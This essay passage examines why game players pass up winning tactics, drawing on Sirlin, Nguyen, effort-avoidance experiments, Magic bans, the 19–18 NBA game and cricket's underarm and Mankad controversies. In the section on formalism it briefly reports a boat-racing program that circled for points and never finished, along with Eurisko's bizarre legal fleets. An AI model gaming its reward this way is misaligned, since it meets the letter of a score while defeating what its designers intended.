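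Some good examples support Sirlin's claim about counters. *What Should Be Banned?* describes a bug in Street Fighter Alpha 2 that let a player land a very damaging "Custom Combo" on any standing opponent. Players usually have to stand to attack, so the bug seemed to make attacking too dangerous. But attackers found they could knock the other player out of the combo, and Sirlin thinks the game remained excellent. In the puzzle game Super Puzzle Fighter II Turbo, another bug turned one special piece into a huge attack. Both players get that piece at about the same time, so one can use it to cancel the other's attack.

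Sirlin estimates, from long experience rather than a count, that players are wrong 99% of the time when they say a tactic is so powerful that it needs banning. But even when a tactic can be countered, players can still dislike the games that result.

The bigger difficulty is Sirlin's definition of playing to win. He says that it is true by definition, so it can't show that anyone ought to play to win. If a club player knowingly gives up 6 points to avoid an ugly wall, Sirlin can fairly say that the player cares about something besides winning, but not that the player has made a mistake. He has a much stronger case against people who refuse to use throws and then insist that they are doing everything they can to win.

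By 2009, according to *Counterproductive Winning*, fighting-game players no longer stigmatized dominant tactics, but they do stigmatize complaining. USC Digital Folklore Archives' *The Fighting Game Scrub* records "scrub" as an insult, and Critpoints' *Scrubs & Johns* (2024) describes a tradition of denouncing scrubs, whom it contrasts with players who nod silently when an opponent beats them. A player who privately finds throws ugly may now use them to avoid ridicule, so using a tactic doesn't prove that a player has no objection to it.

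### Where Sirlin allows restraint

In *Playing to Win Overview*, a later summary of his views, Sirlin concedes that playing to win makes some games less fun. These games seem to offer many options, but when experts play them, only one character or strategy is any good. He blames the designer for this and recommends complaining to the developer or finding another game.

He also has no objection to people who mess around without trying to become good. In answers to readers of *Playing to Win*, he says that winning and losing are useful measures only in formal competition. Readers kept describing situations that were like being stuck on a desert island with one game and one opponent who would never improve. He concedes that holding back might be more fun in such a case.

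Sirlin's main example of a tactic that deserved a ban is Akuma, a hidden character in Super Street Fighter II Turbo. He estimates that Akuma would win at least nine games in ten against any other character. Akuma could throw fireballs in a way that kept an opponent blocking until defeated. Top American players saw at once that every tournament would become Akuma against Akuma, and they banned the character with almost no debate.

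Sirlin says a ban has to be enforceable, exactly defined and warranted. A ban on a character is easy to define and enforce. A server can enforce a ban on "camping," or waiting in one place in a shooting game, by monitoring players' positions, but nobody can define camping exactly. If the limit is three minutes and camping is the best tactic, players will camp for just under three minutes.

The best Japanese players had an unwritten agreement not to use Akuma, which Sirlin calls a "soft ban." A few weaker players still picked him at Japanese tournaments and lost, which delighted the crowd. Upcomer's *SF anniversary collection* also reports that Akuma was soft banned in Japan and hard banned in America.

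Japan's top players also seemed to have a soft ban on another character, Old Sagat, though the case for banning him is much weaker. Experts rank him among the three best characters but don't agree that he is the best. However, he easily beats about half of the others. American players, who were free to use him, rarely chose the characters who couldn't beat him, but those characters flourished in Japan. Many Japanese players believed that the game had much more variety without him.

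This resembles the table for walling. A player who likes variety gains little by giving up Old Sagat alone, since opponents can still choose him, but players can get the variety they want if they all give him up. The soft ban is the clearest example here of a taste turning into a norm. Sirlin wasn't fully convinced that it was warranted, but after ten years of tournaments he thought it was just about reasonable.

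Sirlin lets the variety of characters count when a community decides what its game will be, but not when an individual chooses a move within that game. This is a larger concession than it looks, because variety shouldn't count at all if only winning and losing matter. The distinction is sensible, since a rule that everyone follows keeps the competition equal, while a private rule handicaps only the person who adopts it. But it means that the "actual game" that scrubs fail to play also depends partly on rules that players invented, some of them unwritten.

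### Trying to win for the sake of the struggle

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2019) has a different explanation of why a player might pass up a tactic that would win more often. *Games and the Art of Agency* starts from Bernard Suits's idea that game players take on unnecessary obstacles for the sake of the activity, and then distinguishes two motives. In achievement play, a person wants to win for its own sake or for what winning brings, such as money. In striving play, a person temporarily takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. One player can have both motives.

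Nguyen imagines that he and his wife are evenly matched at racquetball and have exciting games, and that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. He could reasonably refuse, though he should accept if he mainly wanted to win, because the lessons would make the games one-sided and spoil them for both players.

Nguyen thinks a player has to pursue winning wholeheartedly during a game, or the struggle won't be fun. He tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and enjoyed it so much that he kept giving his father money to prolong the game. The boy was acting on the larger purpose of having fun when he should have put it out of his mind and tried to win.

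So during a serious match, Nguyen's striving player may behave exactly as Sirlin recommends. Nguyen (2021) says in *The opacity of play* that the two motives may show only in what people do outside the game. An athlete who quits while still winning, because they no longer enjoy the sport, was probably playing for the struggle.

In the model, a player who refuses lessons in a tactic keeps it out of the considered set. The player then chooses among the remaining tactics only by their chance of winning, and D can be zero throughout the match. To an opponent, this player looks the same as one who has never heard of the tactic.

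This defends players who avoid learning a tactic better than it defends those who know how to throw but refuse to. Another philosopher, Stephanie Patridge, raised a related problem. She argued that if striving players are completely absorbed in winning, they can't ease off when an opponent is having a miserable time.

Nguyen replied that players can step back for a moment, rule out a tactic, and then return to trying to win. When a newcomer to a board game makes a disastrous mistake in the first few moves, Nguyen usually ignores it so that the newcomer can enjoy the rest of the game. He thinks punishing such a mistake is usually right in a chess tournament.

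Nguyen describes a player who rules out a stratagem as deciding to play "a slightly different game." Sirlin accuses scrubs of almost exactly this, but Nguyen does not treat it as a failing.

Nguyen argues in *The right way to play a game* that a game's instructions apply only to people who want to experience that particular game, just as reading the words in order matters only to someone who wants to read a novel. There is nothing wrong with swatting mosquitoes with *The Brothers Karamazov*, but a review based on that use would be worthless. Similarly, friends who ban throws at home do nothing wrong, but they are poorly placed to judge how good tournament Street Fighter is.

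Nguyen mostly describes players whom Sirlin doesn't address. Sirlin says at the start of the overview that his advice is for people trying to win. In the original chapter, he went further and told readers that the objective of winning was "good and right and true." Nguyen answers that claim by showing that a sensible person can have a good reason not to want as many wins as possible.

The two also disagree less than they seem to, because Sirlin cares about the struggle too. He says experts who use every tactic have more fun than scrubs, since guessing an opponent's every move and counter is more satisfying than a lucky win. If he is right, a striving player who refuses to learn about throws misses out on a better struggle.

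Whether a new tactic improves or ruins the struggle depends on how well opponents can respond. In the racquetball example, only one player gets lessons and the other is the only available opponent, which is close to Sirlin's desert island. Street Fighter players have many opponents, and if those opponents can learn to deal with throws, everyone's games may become more interesting. Nobody could learn to deal with Akuma, so a striving player had as much reason as Sirlin to want him banned.

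### What players pay for style

None of these writers measures how much chance of winning players will give up for style. Nguyen mentions chess players whom others disparage for "ugly, albeit effective" games, but gives no figure for how much the ugliness helped them. The judo player in Commoncog's account can't know how many more matches they would have won with the high collar grip.

The careers of famous stylists also don't show whether a taste for beautiful play loses games. English-speaking Go players often describe the Japanese professional Otake Hideo as obsessed with good shape, meaning the efficient arrangement of stones. In a forum discussion, Knotwilg and Fairbairn's *Otake Hideo 9p retires from Pro*, John Fairbairn says he has never come across this version of Otake's aesthetic in Japanese. Otake did write about beauty, but he liked to talk about rhythm, and he found a break in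 it ugly. His tastes, whatever they were, didn't keep him from winning a major title, the 1978 Meijin, by four games to two. He might have won more without them, or his sense of beauty might have helped him find good moves.

An experiment could measure how much chance of winning chess players will give up for style. Researchers would choose positions with two good moves, one that independent judges found elegant and one that they found ugly but that was more likely to win. They would ask each player which move was stronger and exclude anyone who got it wrong, since those players might choose the elegant move because they thought it was stronger. The remaining players would then play on from the position, and the researchers would record which move they chose.

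Suppose a player chooses an elegant move over an ugly one when it lowers the chance of winning by 3 percentage points, but not when it lowers it by 8. The most that player will give up for style is between 3 and 8 points. If winning became worth twice as much and the dislike of ugly play stayed the same, that limit should fall by half, to between 1.5 and 4 points.

Stakes can change how people play. In an example from the philosopher Adrian Currie, which Nguyen discusses in his reply to critics, party guests are playing a silly game in which they try to pull paper bags off one another's heads. When a rich friend promises a collection of Fabergé eggs to the next winner, everyone becomes much more serious. Nguyen adds that players who were already trying as hard as they could would not change.

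The researchers would therefore need to offer a prize that players wanted, without accidentally rewarding beauty. Sirlin notes that some chess tournaments give prizes for brilliant moves. A player hoping for such a prize might choose the elegant move for the money.

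## Effort and boredom

A player can know that a tactic wins, have nothing against it, expect no trouble from anyone for using it, and still decide that it is too much work. In the model this is effort, E, which covers everything the player must do to prepare or carry out a tactic, such as calculating, memorizing, repeating the same moves, or sitting at the board for another two hours.

Effort differs from inability as a reason to avoid a tactic because the player could do the work. A large enough prize would get a reluctant club member to wall for four hours, but no prize would enable an average player to calculate 20 moves ahead. Effort also differs from taste because the objection goes away if someone else does the work. If the club let members have an assistant shuffle the pieces for them, a member who avoided walling only because it was tedious would take it up, while one who found walls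 ugly would still avoid it.

E includes only the player's own boredom. An opponent's boredom with walling can affect the player's choice through the opponent's complaints (S) or the player's view of what the game is for (R).

### Avoiding mental work

In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) tested psychologists' long-held assumption that people avoid hard thinking much as they avoid physical work. They knew of no earlier direct experimental test. In their first experiment, 43 people repeatedly chose between two decks of cards, each card showing a colored number. If the number was blue, the participant said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck, the color matched the previous card's 90% of the time, so the participant could mostly keep doing the same task. In the other, it matched only 10%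 of the time, so the participant had to keep switching. Nobody told participants about this difference, and they could choose either deck at any time.

Over 500 cards, participants chose the easier deck 68% of the time on average, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

Participants believed the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they weren't choosing the easier deck to leave early. Avoiding mistakes doesn't explain the choice either, since fourteen people made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time. Another 12 said they noticed no difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was, yet they chose the easier one 71% of the time. So players may avoid a tactic because it takes effort, even if they can't say that this is the reason.

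In four further experiments of this kind, participants chose the easier option 61% to 73% of the time on average. The 73% came from subtraction, where people preferred problems like 57 − 12 to problems like 52 − 17, which need an extra step. *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* reports the same tendency. Participants could follow a color cue or make a judgment about quantities, and they chose the color cue 87% of the time.

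*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports that 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQs were slightly more likely to choose it, the opposite of what we would expect if people avoided the harder option because they couldn't do it. Ability still matters, though. In one experiment by Kool and colleagues, the people who slowed down most when switching tasks were also the most likely to avoid switching. Weaker players can find work more effortful even when they are able to do it.

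Not everyone avoids effort. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* describes experiments that adjusted the difficulty to each person's skill. When the two options were close in difficulty, participants were largely indifferent, and some preferred the harder one. People also do crosswords for fun, and Nguyen's striving player wants a struggle. Kool and colleagues compare crossword solvers to weight lifters, for whom effort still counts against the activity but other rewards outweigh it. They claim that people will choose the easier option when the harder one offers nothing extra.

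The card experiments can't show how much chance of winning people would give up to avoid thinking, because the harder deck had no advantage. In an experiment that came closer to measuring this, players of a simple computer game had to either fill or clear a board of 88 cells, four at a time. One key added pieces and the other removed them, but a randomly changing color determined which did which. Players who switched from filling to clearing therefore had to reverse all their responses to the colors.

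In most games, the board jumped to a new state. A player who had been filling it might find it nearly empty and could then finish sooner by clearing it. After a jump, players stuck with the slower goal 43% of the time. They chose the slower goal 34% of the time at the start of a game, when they had no earlier goal to abandon.

These players accepted more key presses in order to think less, so reducing mental work can mean more tedium. Walling takes a lot of patience but little thought, so the experiments are better evidence about why players avoid a difficult opening than about why they avoid walling.

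Small payments affected players' choices. When Kool and colleagues paid another group one or ten cents per completed game, players chose the slower goal 32% of the time after a jump and 30% at the start. One cent seemed to work as well as ten, although the one-cent group had only 14 people. Kool and Botvinick (2014) take this and related research to mean that people reliably make this kind of mental effort only when they have an incentive.

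### When a small gain isn't worth the work

If effort is the only drawback, a player should decline a tactic whenever its extra chance of winning, multiplied by the value of a win, is less than the effort it takes, E. Walling adds six percentage points to the chance of winning and takes 8 points of effort, so it is worthwhile only if a win is worth more than about 133 points (8 ÷ 0.06). A member who values a win at 100 would gain only 6 points from walling, so continuing to attack isn't a mistake.

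Preparation is a little different because the player does the work once and can use it in many games. Suppose a chess player could memorize a rare opening in 40 hours. It would come up in one game in ten and raise the chance of winning that game by five percentage points. Over the next 100 games, it would add half a win on average, or one win for every 80 hours of study. Someone who plays for fun could reasonably skip it, while a professional who expected to play a thousand more games might learn it.

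The professional also has to consider other uses for those 40 hours. If spending them on endgames raised the chance of winning each game by one percentage point, it would bring one extra win per 100 games. Even a player who cared only about winning should then study endgames first, and might not use the opening for years.

### Players who put up with tedium

Many players use dull tactics even when nobody is paying them. Soren Johnson, a game designer who worked on the Civilization series, argued in *Water Finds a Crack* (Game Developer, 2011) that "given the opportunity, players will optimize the fun out of a game."

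In Civilization, players build empires by founding cities and choosing what each city produces. Chopping down a forest in Civilization 3 gave the nearest city 10 units of production, and workers could later replant the forest and chop it down again. The best policy was to keep doing this on every available tile. Johnson calls this "tedious and mind-numbing" and says it killed the fun for people who wanted to play optimally.

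Another tactic was to cover the map with tiny cities. A city could use one tile for each citizen, plus its own tile for free. An empire of 100 citizens could therefore use 150 tiles if it had 50 cities of two citizens, but only 105 if it had five cities of 20. Small cities made the hardest difficulty levels very easy, but managing 100 of them was extremely tedious. In the role-playing game Morrowind, players spent hours running into walls to raise their character's Athletics skill.

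Johnson thinks such players undervalue their own time. They like the safe, easy reward at first, and the game feels like a grind only later. In the model, they underestimate E. Each replanted forest takes a few clicks and soon brings a reward, while the boredom builds up over hours. He also claims that a player who has discovered a trick like this can never again play without it.

That last claim is probably too strong. Johnson was writing from experience and gives no counts, and a designer is more likely to hear from players who chopped forests all night than from those who stopped after ten turns. But his examples do show that tedium doesn't reliably keep players away from a winning tactic. They are also compatible with the card experiments, because a Civilization player gains something from every forest chopped, while participants gained nothing by choosing the harder deck.

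The tedium of a tactic also depends on how carefully the player carries it out. One reader replied to Johnson that he had built more than 200 colonies in a related game, Alpha Centauri, to avoid tedious management. He looked after four or five good cities and ignored the rest.

Johnson says that in multiplayer games, anyone who skips the chores falls behind, so players may do them even if they would all prefer a faster game. His team responded by changing the rules. In earlier Civilization games, for example, a city wasted any production left over when it finished a building, so players visited every city every turn to prevent this. Civilization 4 carried the surplus over to the next project, so players no longer gained anything from these visits.

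### The 19–18 game

The stakes are higher in professional sport than in a game of Civilization. On November 22, 1950, the Fort Wayne Pistons basketball team visited the Minneapolis Lakers, the champions, who had lost only one home game the previous season. According to Thornley's *Minneapolis Lakers 19-18 Loss*, the Pistons' coach, Murray Mendenhall, ordered his center to do nothing until the Lakers came out to meet him. The center stood in the middle of the court with the ball on his hip. The Pistons held the ball for up to three minutes at a time, and a player who got tired of holding it tossed it to a teammate.

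The crowd of 7,021 booed and stamped their feet. The Pistons won 19–18 with a basket in the last nine seconds. The total of 37 points is still the lowest in NBA history. The next lowest is 83, according to Statitudes' *On This Day (Nov. 22)*.

Stalling can help a weaker team because luck matters more in a short contest. In a simplified game of separate points, a team that wins each point 40% of the time would win 27% of games lasting nine points, but only about 2% of games lasting 101. We can't tell from one narrow victory how much stalling helped the Pistons, but the Lakers' Jim Pollard later said that his team won whenever the two played an ordinary game.

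Boredom didn't deter Mendenhall, who asked afterward, "We won, didn't we?" The spectators' boredom was more of a problem. The league's president, Maurice Podoloff, complained that the teams had disregarded the fans, and the teams reportedly made a "gentleman's agreement" not to stall like that again. No NBA team ever stalled for a whole game again. If the agreement was the reason, the norm grew out of the spectators' boredom. Another Laker, Vern Mikkelsen, thought it mattered that the game was in Minneapolis, because Mendenhall wasn't alienating his own fans.

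But teams still stalled late in games. A team with a small lead would hold the ball, and its opponents would foul to get it back. In one 1954 playoff game, 75 of the 144 points came from free throws, Dockterman writes in *Time*. "Boy, was it dull!" recalled Danny Biasone, the owner of the Syracuse Nationals, in an interview that Nothing But Nylon quotes.

Biasone proposed a shot clock, which gives a team 24 seconds to shoot or lose the ball. The league introduced it for the 1954–55 season, nearly four years after the 19–18 game. According to Bandera, teams averaged 93.1 points that season, up 13.6 from the year before, and the two teams' combined shots per game rose from 150.7 to 172.8. Snopes quotes Podoloff calling the rule "the salvation of professional basketball" and reporting a 57% rise in receipts. Podoloff was not a neutral judge, but the rise in shots shows that teams had been playing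 slowly by choice.

### Slow decks in Magic

Magic: The Gathering is a card game in which players build their own decks. Its publisher, Wizards of the Coast, bans certain cards from tournaments, often because they make a deck too strong. The company's *May 3, 2013, DCI Banned & Restricted List Announcement* (2013), however, banned the card Second Sunrise from a tournament format named Modern because it led to long turns. The format had "no dominant deck," but a deck nicknamed Eggs used Second Sunrise to bring back spent cards, often until the player had drawn the entire deck, and a "single turn might take fifteen minutes or more."

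When time runs out in a round, players get five more turns, which usually take a few minutes. A fifteen-minute turn at that point delayed the next round for the whole tournament. The publisher said that over a day this could mean "an extra hour of waiting for everyone else." It chose to ban Second Sunrise to make such long turns less likely without banning a card that other decks used.

The Eggs player had plenty to do during those fifteen minutes, so it was mainly the opponent and everyone waiting for the next round who got bored. Eggs players evidently thought the effort was worthwhile, since they kept bringing the deck to tournaments.

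Wizards of the Coast later banned two cards for slowing play as well as for their strength. Its *April 24, 2017, Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2017) removed Sensei's Divining Top from the Legacy format. The deck that used it had been the best in the format for some time, but that alone was "not necessarily enough" for a ban. Players also had to use the card repeatedly, which "slows down match play and leads to tournament delays." In August 2024, the company banned Nadu, Winged Wisdom from Modern. *On Banning Nadu, Winged Wisdom in Modern* (Wizards of the Coast, 2024) says that the card "threatens to monopolize people's time" and could remain a problem "even at weaker win rates."

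A ban also makes it harder to tell whether players would avoid a tactic by choice. Modern players had to give up Second Sunrise when it was banned in May 2013, whatever they thought of fifteen-minute turns.

### When a program does the work

Suppose a Civilization 3 player has 50 workers replanting and chopping forests for 200 turns, and each worker needs one order a turn. At three seconds an order, the player would spend more than eight hours clicking. A program trained only to win doesn't get bored and could give all 10,000 orders with little trouble. If the extra production wins games, training will reinforce the tactic.

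Most people may leave their forests alone because of the clicking, so the program's different behavior doesn't show that people have a norm against the tactic. A player who objected only to the clicking would gladly let a program take over the workers. Automation makes the tactic practical by removing that effort, and it doesn't override anyone's idea of how people ought to play.

Calculation takes programs time and electricity too, and longer games mean that a program can play fewer of them during training. Some designers also account for time, though not boredom, in the reward signal by discounting later rewards, so that a quick win counts for more than a slow one.

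How hard a question seems to a person may be a poor guide to how much computation a program needs to answer it. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to judge how fair and how fun 121 board games would be before anyone played them. Some of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the amount they wrote varied widely and unpredictably.

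A reward signal that counts only wins does not penalize effort, but designers can add a penalty that works more like human effort. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a program that is penalized when its choices depart from a simpler default policy. Its designers trained it on the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the color a word is printed in, even when the word spells a different color. Given a choice between two versions of the task, the program tended to avoid the one with more conflicts between word and color, as people do.

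Tedium can also protect other players. If a tactic is so dull that few people use it, players may never need a norm against it. They may object for the first time once a program uses it in every game, so the lack of an earlier norm doesn't prove that they are happy to face it.

Automation can also remove an objection to a tactic. If two programs played each other, a turn that takes a person fifteen minutes might take seconds, and the publisher's stated reason for banning Second Sunrise would no longer apply.

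## Breaking the spirit of the rules

Reluctance, the R in the model, applies when the written rules allow a tactic but a player thinks using it would defeat the purpose of the game. One member of the invented club won't wall because they think the game ought to be a fight. They would refuse even if nobody were watching and the opponent were a stranger who didn't mind, so fear of mockery isn't the reason. They also think a game full of walls is no longer the game everyone sat down to play, so their refusal is more than a matter of taste.

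Sirlin rejects unwritten rules of this kind. Philosophers of sport have argued about them for decades, and much of the argument starts from the work of Bernard Suits.

### Unnecessary obstacles

Suits (1967) begins *What Is a Game?* with the idea that players deliberately choose inefficient means. Runners go around a track when they could cut across the infield, and golfers use a club to hit the ball from hundreds of yards away when they could walk to the hole and drop it in.

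He then objects that golfers try to be as efficient as possible within the rules, and that nobody becomes more of a golfer by playing sloppily. The inefficiency must therefore come from the rules that players accept, not from how hard they try under them.

The paper builds a definition of game-playing on this point, and Suits restated it in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) sets out the four parts of the book's version:

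- A goal that someone could reach without playing at all, such as getting over a bar. (Winning is a separate goal, which exists only inside the game.)
- The means that players may use to reach it.
- Rules that forbid more efficient means, such as a trampoline.
- An attitude, in which players accept these limits just so that they can play the game.

In his short version, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles."

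Suppose the rules of the high jump banned ladders and trampolines, but the people who wrote them forgot about springs in shoes. An athlete with springs could clear the bar easily without breaking a rule. The other jumpers would have good reason to complain, since they accepted the rules in order to make the jump difficult. The athlete could answer that the written rules are the only obstacles anyone agreed to. Suits's definition explains why the others care, but it doesn't by itself show that the athlete did anything wrong.

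### What binds a player

Formalists would side with an athlete who follows the written rules but breaks their spirit. They hold that a sport consists only of its written rules, so a player who follows them has done all that the game requires. In the strict version, which comes from Suits, anyone who breaks a rule has stopped playing and so can't really win.

Formalism has the advantage that players can look up what they are agreeing to. It also describes the situation of a program that has only the rules and a score. Eurisko, for example, designed bizarre but legal fleets for a war game, and a boat-racing program circled for points and never finished the race.

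In *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, MacRae (2023) rejects the strict view that a player who breaks the rules cannot win. An illegal chess move is void, but a hockey player who holds a faster opponent commits a foul, and hockey's rules include a penalty for it. Referees also miss some fouls, so cheats sometimes win.

A formalist could accept all this and still say that legal tactics are fine. The harder objection to formalism is that written rules don't cover situations the rule makers never imagined, and don't show whether a rule is a good one. The philosopher Scott Kretchmar replies that people create rules to provide a challenge that is neither too easy nor too hard, which gives formalists a way to judge them. But he thereby concedes that the rules have a purpose, and an opponent of the spring-heeled jumper could appeal to the same purpose.

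Fred D'Agostino proposed in 1981 that players are bound by both the rules and the "ethos" of the game, the unofficial conventions that determine how the rules apply in practice. No written rule requires soccer players to kick the ball out of play when someone is hurt, but other players will blame anyone who doesn't. Friends playing soccer in a park often ignore the offside rule, which would not be accepted in a World Cup final.

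The same act can therefore be acceptable in one group and not in another. A columnist for Skyd Magazine writes that in ultimate, a flying-disc sport in which players call their own fouls, calling two time-outs in a row to upset the other team's rhythm makes a player "an asshole." By contrast, a professional football coach who calls a time-out to unsettle a kicker is considered clever. The columnist also thinks men's club teams use more tricks than college teams but have better sportsmanship, because club players agree about which tricks are part of the game.

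Relying on conventions is a problem because conventions can be bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a convention of never passing to a Black player would count as part of the ethos if enough players followed it. William Morgan, who defends conventionalism, answers that players can judge ordinary conventions by deeper ones, such as the amateur ideal of playing for love of the game. But the same problem arises with deeper conventions. English amateurs and American professionals in the 19th century disagreed about what sport was for, and their conventions alone can't show which side was right.

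Robert Simon and John Russell are broad internalists, meaning they look for principles that make the best sense of a sport. Russell's example is a baseball game from 1887. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just scored when he got in the way of the Brooklyn catcher, who was trying to tag the next Louisville runner. The rules banned runners from interfering with fielders, but Mack was no longer a runner once he had scored. The umpire called the next runner out anyway.

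Russell thinks the umpire was right, because otherwise teams would have turned baseball into a "nine-inning-long wrestling match." Baseball tests running, batting, throwing and catching, and wrestling would have displaced these skills. Officials later changed the rule to cover players in Mack's position.

Critics object that such principles are too vague to settle many disputes. Two people can agree that a sport should reward excellence but disagree about which skills count. In *What Goals?*, Lopez Frias (2026) thinks the view also fails to distinguish three things: the result players try to achieve, the challenge the rules create, and people's reasons for playing, such as money, exercise or fun. Someone playing for exercise and someone playing for a living may both understand the challenge and still want different things from a rule.

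### The underarm ball

On February 1, 1981, Australia and New Zealand played the third match of a best-of-five cricket final in Melbourne, with the series level at one win each. According to Te Ara's *Trevor Chappell bowls underarm*, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie the match. A batter scores six, normally the most possible from one ball, by hitting the ball over the boundary without a bounce. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to bowl underarm. Trevor rolled the ball along the ground, which made a six almost impossible.

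Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Fraser, called the delivery "contrary to the traditions of the game," and New Zealand's prime minister, Robert Muldoon, called it an act of cowardice. The New Daily's *Underarm bowling incident* (2018) reports that when Australia toured New Zealand a year later, a spectator mocked Greg Chappell by rolling a lawn bowl onto the field as he walked out to bat.

The rules of the time allowed underarm bowling, so a formalist has no complaint about it. The Australians did break a different rule, though few people remember the match for that. NZHistory's *Trevor Chappell bowls underarm* notes that the umpires should have disallowed the ball because the Australians had put their fielders in the wrong places. New Zealand would then have received a run and another ball.

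Underarm bowling had disappeared from serious cricket in the 19th century, according to NZHistory's *Underarm bowling incident*, but that isn't enough to establish a convention against it. Bowlers may have given it up simply because batters found overarm bowling harder to hit. Conventionalists have better evidence in Wisden Cricket Monthly (1981), which reprinted a warning it had published 20 months earlier. The writer had been waiting "with trepidation" for a bowler to roll the last ball when the other side needed six. So at least one person had thought of the tactic and objected to it before anyone used it in such a match.

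Simon and Russell's approach explains the objection more directly. Cricket is a contest between batter and bowler, and the rolled ball ended that contest. A bowler can also prevent a six by aiming at the batter's feet, but unlike rolling the ball, this is hard to do, and a small error gives the batter an easy hit.

The tactic gained Australia very little. McKechnie, the batter, was tenth in New Zealand's order. If he had a 1 in 30 chance of hitting a six, and a tie is worth half a win, rolling the ball improved Australia's expected result by 1.7 percentage points. On the model's scale, where a win is worth 100, a captain with an R of only 2 would have refused. The fact that other captains hadn't tried it is therefore weak evidence of how strongly they felt.

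Citizendium's *Australia v New Zealand at Melbourne Cricket Ground, 1980–81* reports that the Australian board took no action against the Chappells, but that the incident led to a change in the Laws of cricket. An underarm ball is now illegal unless the two sides have agreed to allow it.

### Running out the non-striker

Cricketers still disagree about another tactic. Two batters stand at opposite ends of the pitch and score runs by swapping ends. While one faces the bowler, the other, called the non-striker, waits at the bowler's end. If the non-striker sets off before the bowler releases the ball, a two-meter head start shortens the run by about 11%.

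The bowler can punish this by stopping and breaking the wicket at that end with the ball, which puts the non-striker out. Players often call this a "Mankad," after Vinoo Mankad of India, who dismissed the Australian Bill Brown this way in 1947. RNZ (2022) reports that the dismissal was legal but that many people considered it against the spirit of the game.

In cricket, a bowler can run out a non-striker who leaves the crease early. The Marylebone Cricket Club (MCC), which writes the Laws, used to list this dismissal under Law 41, "Unfair play." In 2022 MCC moved it to Law 38, "Run out," without changing the wording. MCC's Laws manager, Fraser Stewart, argued that people always treat the bowler as the villain when "it is the non-striker who is stealing the ground," according to Sky Sports' *'Mankad' dismissals no longer deemed unfair, saliva banned* (2022).

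A strict formalist should think that nothing important changed, since bowlers could do the same thing before and after the move. The old heading might count as part of the text, but it didn't make the dismissal illegal.

Stewart's argument is closer to Simon and Russell's. The non-striker gains ground without any skill that cricket tests, and the threat of a run-out protects the contest. But someone who objects to the run-out could use the same approach to reach the opposite verdict, since cricket tests batting against bowling and this dismissal involves neither, so the charge of vagueness seems fair here.

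For a conventionalist, whether a tactic breaks the spirit of the rules depends on whose conventions count. In a September statement, MCC (2022) called cricket "a broad church" and said the spirit in which people play it is equally varied.

Even the written law had to be read in light of its purpose. MCC's *Law on non striker leaving their ground* (2023) explains that some people thought the law allowed bowlers to run out the non-striker after going through the bowling action. MCC said this was never the intention and reworded the law.

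It is unclear whether the 2022 move changed what players do. The move took effect on October 1, and RNZ reported that international cricket adopted it too. Four months later, *A tactic that went against the spirit of cricket* (2023) referred to a "growing number" of these dismissals but gave no counts. The growth may also have started earlier. India's Deepti Sharma ended a match at Lord's by running out England's Charlie Dean a week before the move took effect.

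Some captains went on refusing the dismissal, evidently because they didn't think its new heading in the Laws had settled the matter. In January 2023 Rohit Sharma of India withdrew an appeal against Sri Lanka's Dasun Shanaka, who was two runs short of a century. Sri Lanka had almost no chance of winning by then, so Sharma gave up very little. That September, Bangladesh's captain, Litton Das, called back New Zealand's Ish Sodhi after the umpire had given him out, while the result was still open.

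A proper answer would require counts of how often bowlers attempted the run-out before and after October 2022, and how often non-strikers left early. Without the second count, a low number of dismissals would be ambiguous, because bowlers might still think the tactic wrong, or batters might have started to expect it and stayed where they were.

### When a tournament rewards it

Players have less reason to respect the spirit of a match when they can gain by losing it. Lopez Frias notes that players in a larger competition may aim to tie or lose. The warning in Wisden Cricket Monthly dates from a dispute of this kind. In 1979 Brian Rose, the captain of the English county Somerset, ended his team's innings after a single over, or set of six balls. His decision lost Somerset the match but protected the statistic that would take the team through to the next round. The authorities expelled Somerset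 from the competition.

Something similar happened in women's doubles badminton at the 2012 Olympics. The organizers had replaced a knockout with a group stage, and each pair's place in its group determined whom it would meet next. The Chinese pair Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang had already qualified, and losing their last group match would ensure that they could not meet another Chinese pair until the final. They served into the net and hit easy shots out, and their South Korean opponents, who had also qualified, did much the same while the crowd booed.

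The Chinese pair, top seeds Wang and Yu, managed to lose. The winners of a later match, between another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair, would now face them in the quarterfinal, so both of those pairs tried to lose as well.

The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs for breaking its code of conduct, which required players to use their best efforts to win. The rules of play let anyone hit a shuttlecock into the net, but the players had still broken a written rule, so the case doesn't fit the definition of R perfectly. Yu defended their play as using the rules. The federation later changed the format so that a draw decides whom the second-placed pairs meet, which makes it much harder to choose an opponent by losing.

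In soccer, the clearest case is a qualifying match for the 1994 Caribbean Cup, in which Barbados had to beat Grenada by two goals to reach the finals. The organizers had ruled out draws. If the scores were level after 90 minutes, the teams would play extra time until someone scored, and that goal would count double.

Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored with about seven minutes left. At 2–1, Barbados would win the match but go out of the tournament. With about three minutes to go, its players deliberately put the ball into their own net to make the score 2–2. Grenada then needed a goal at either end, because it would go through if it won 3–2 or lost 3–2. Barbados defended both goals for the last few minutes, scored in extra time, and went through with an official score of 4–2.

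A rough calculation shows why the own goal made sense. A team that averages 1.5 goals per match has about a 5% chance of scoring in any given three minutes. If two such teams play for up to 30 minutes and stop at the first goal, each has about a 32% chance of scoring it. Barbados also risked Grenada scoring before extra time, but the own goal would have been worth it even if that risk were large.

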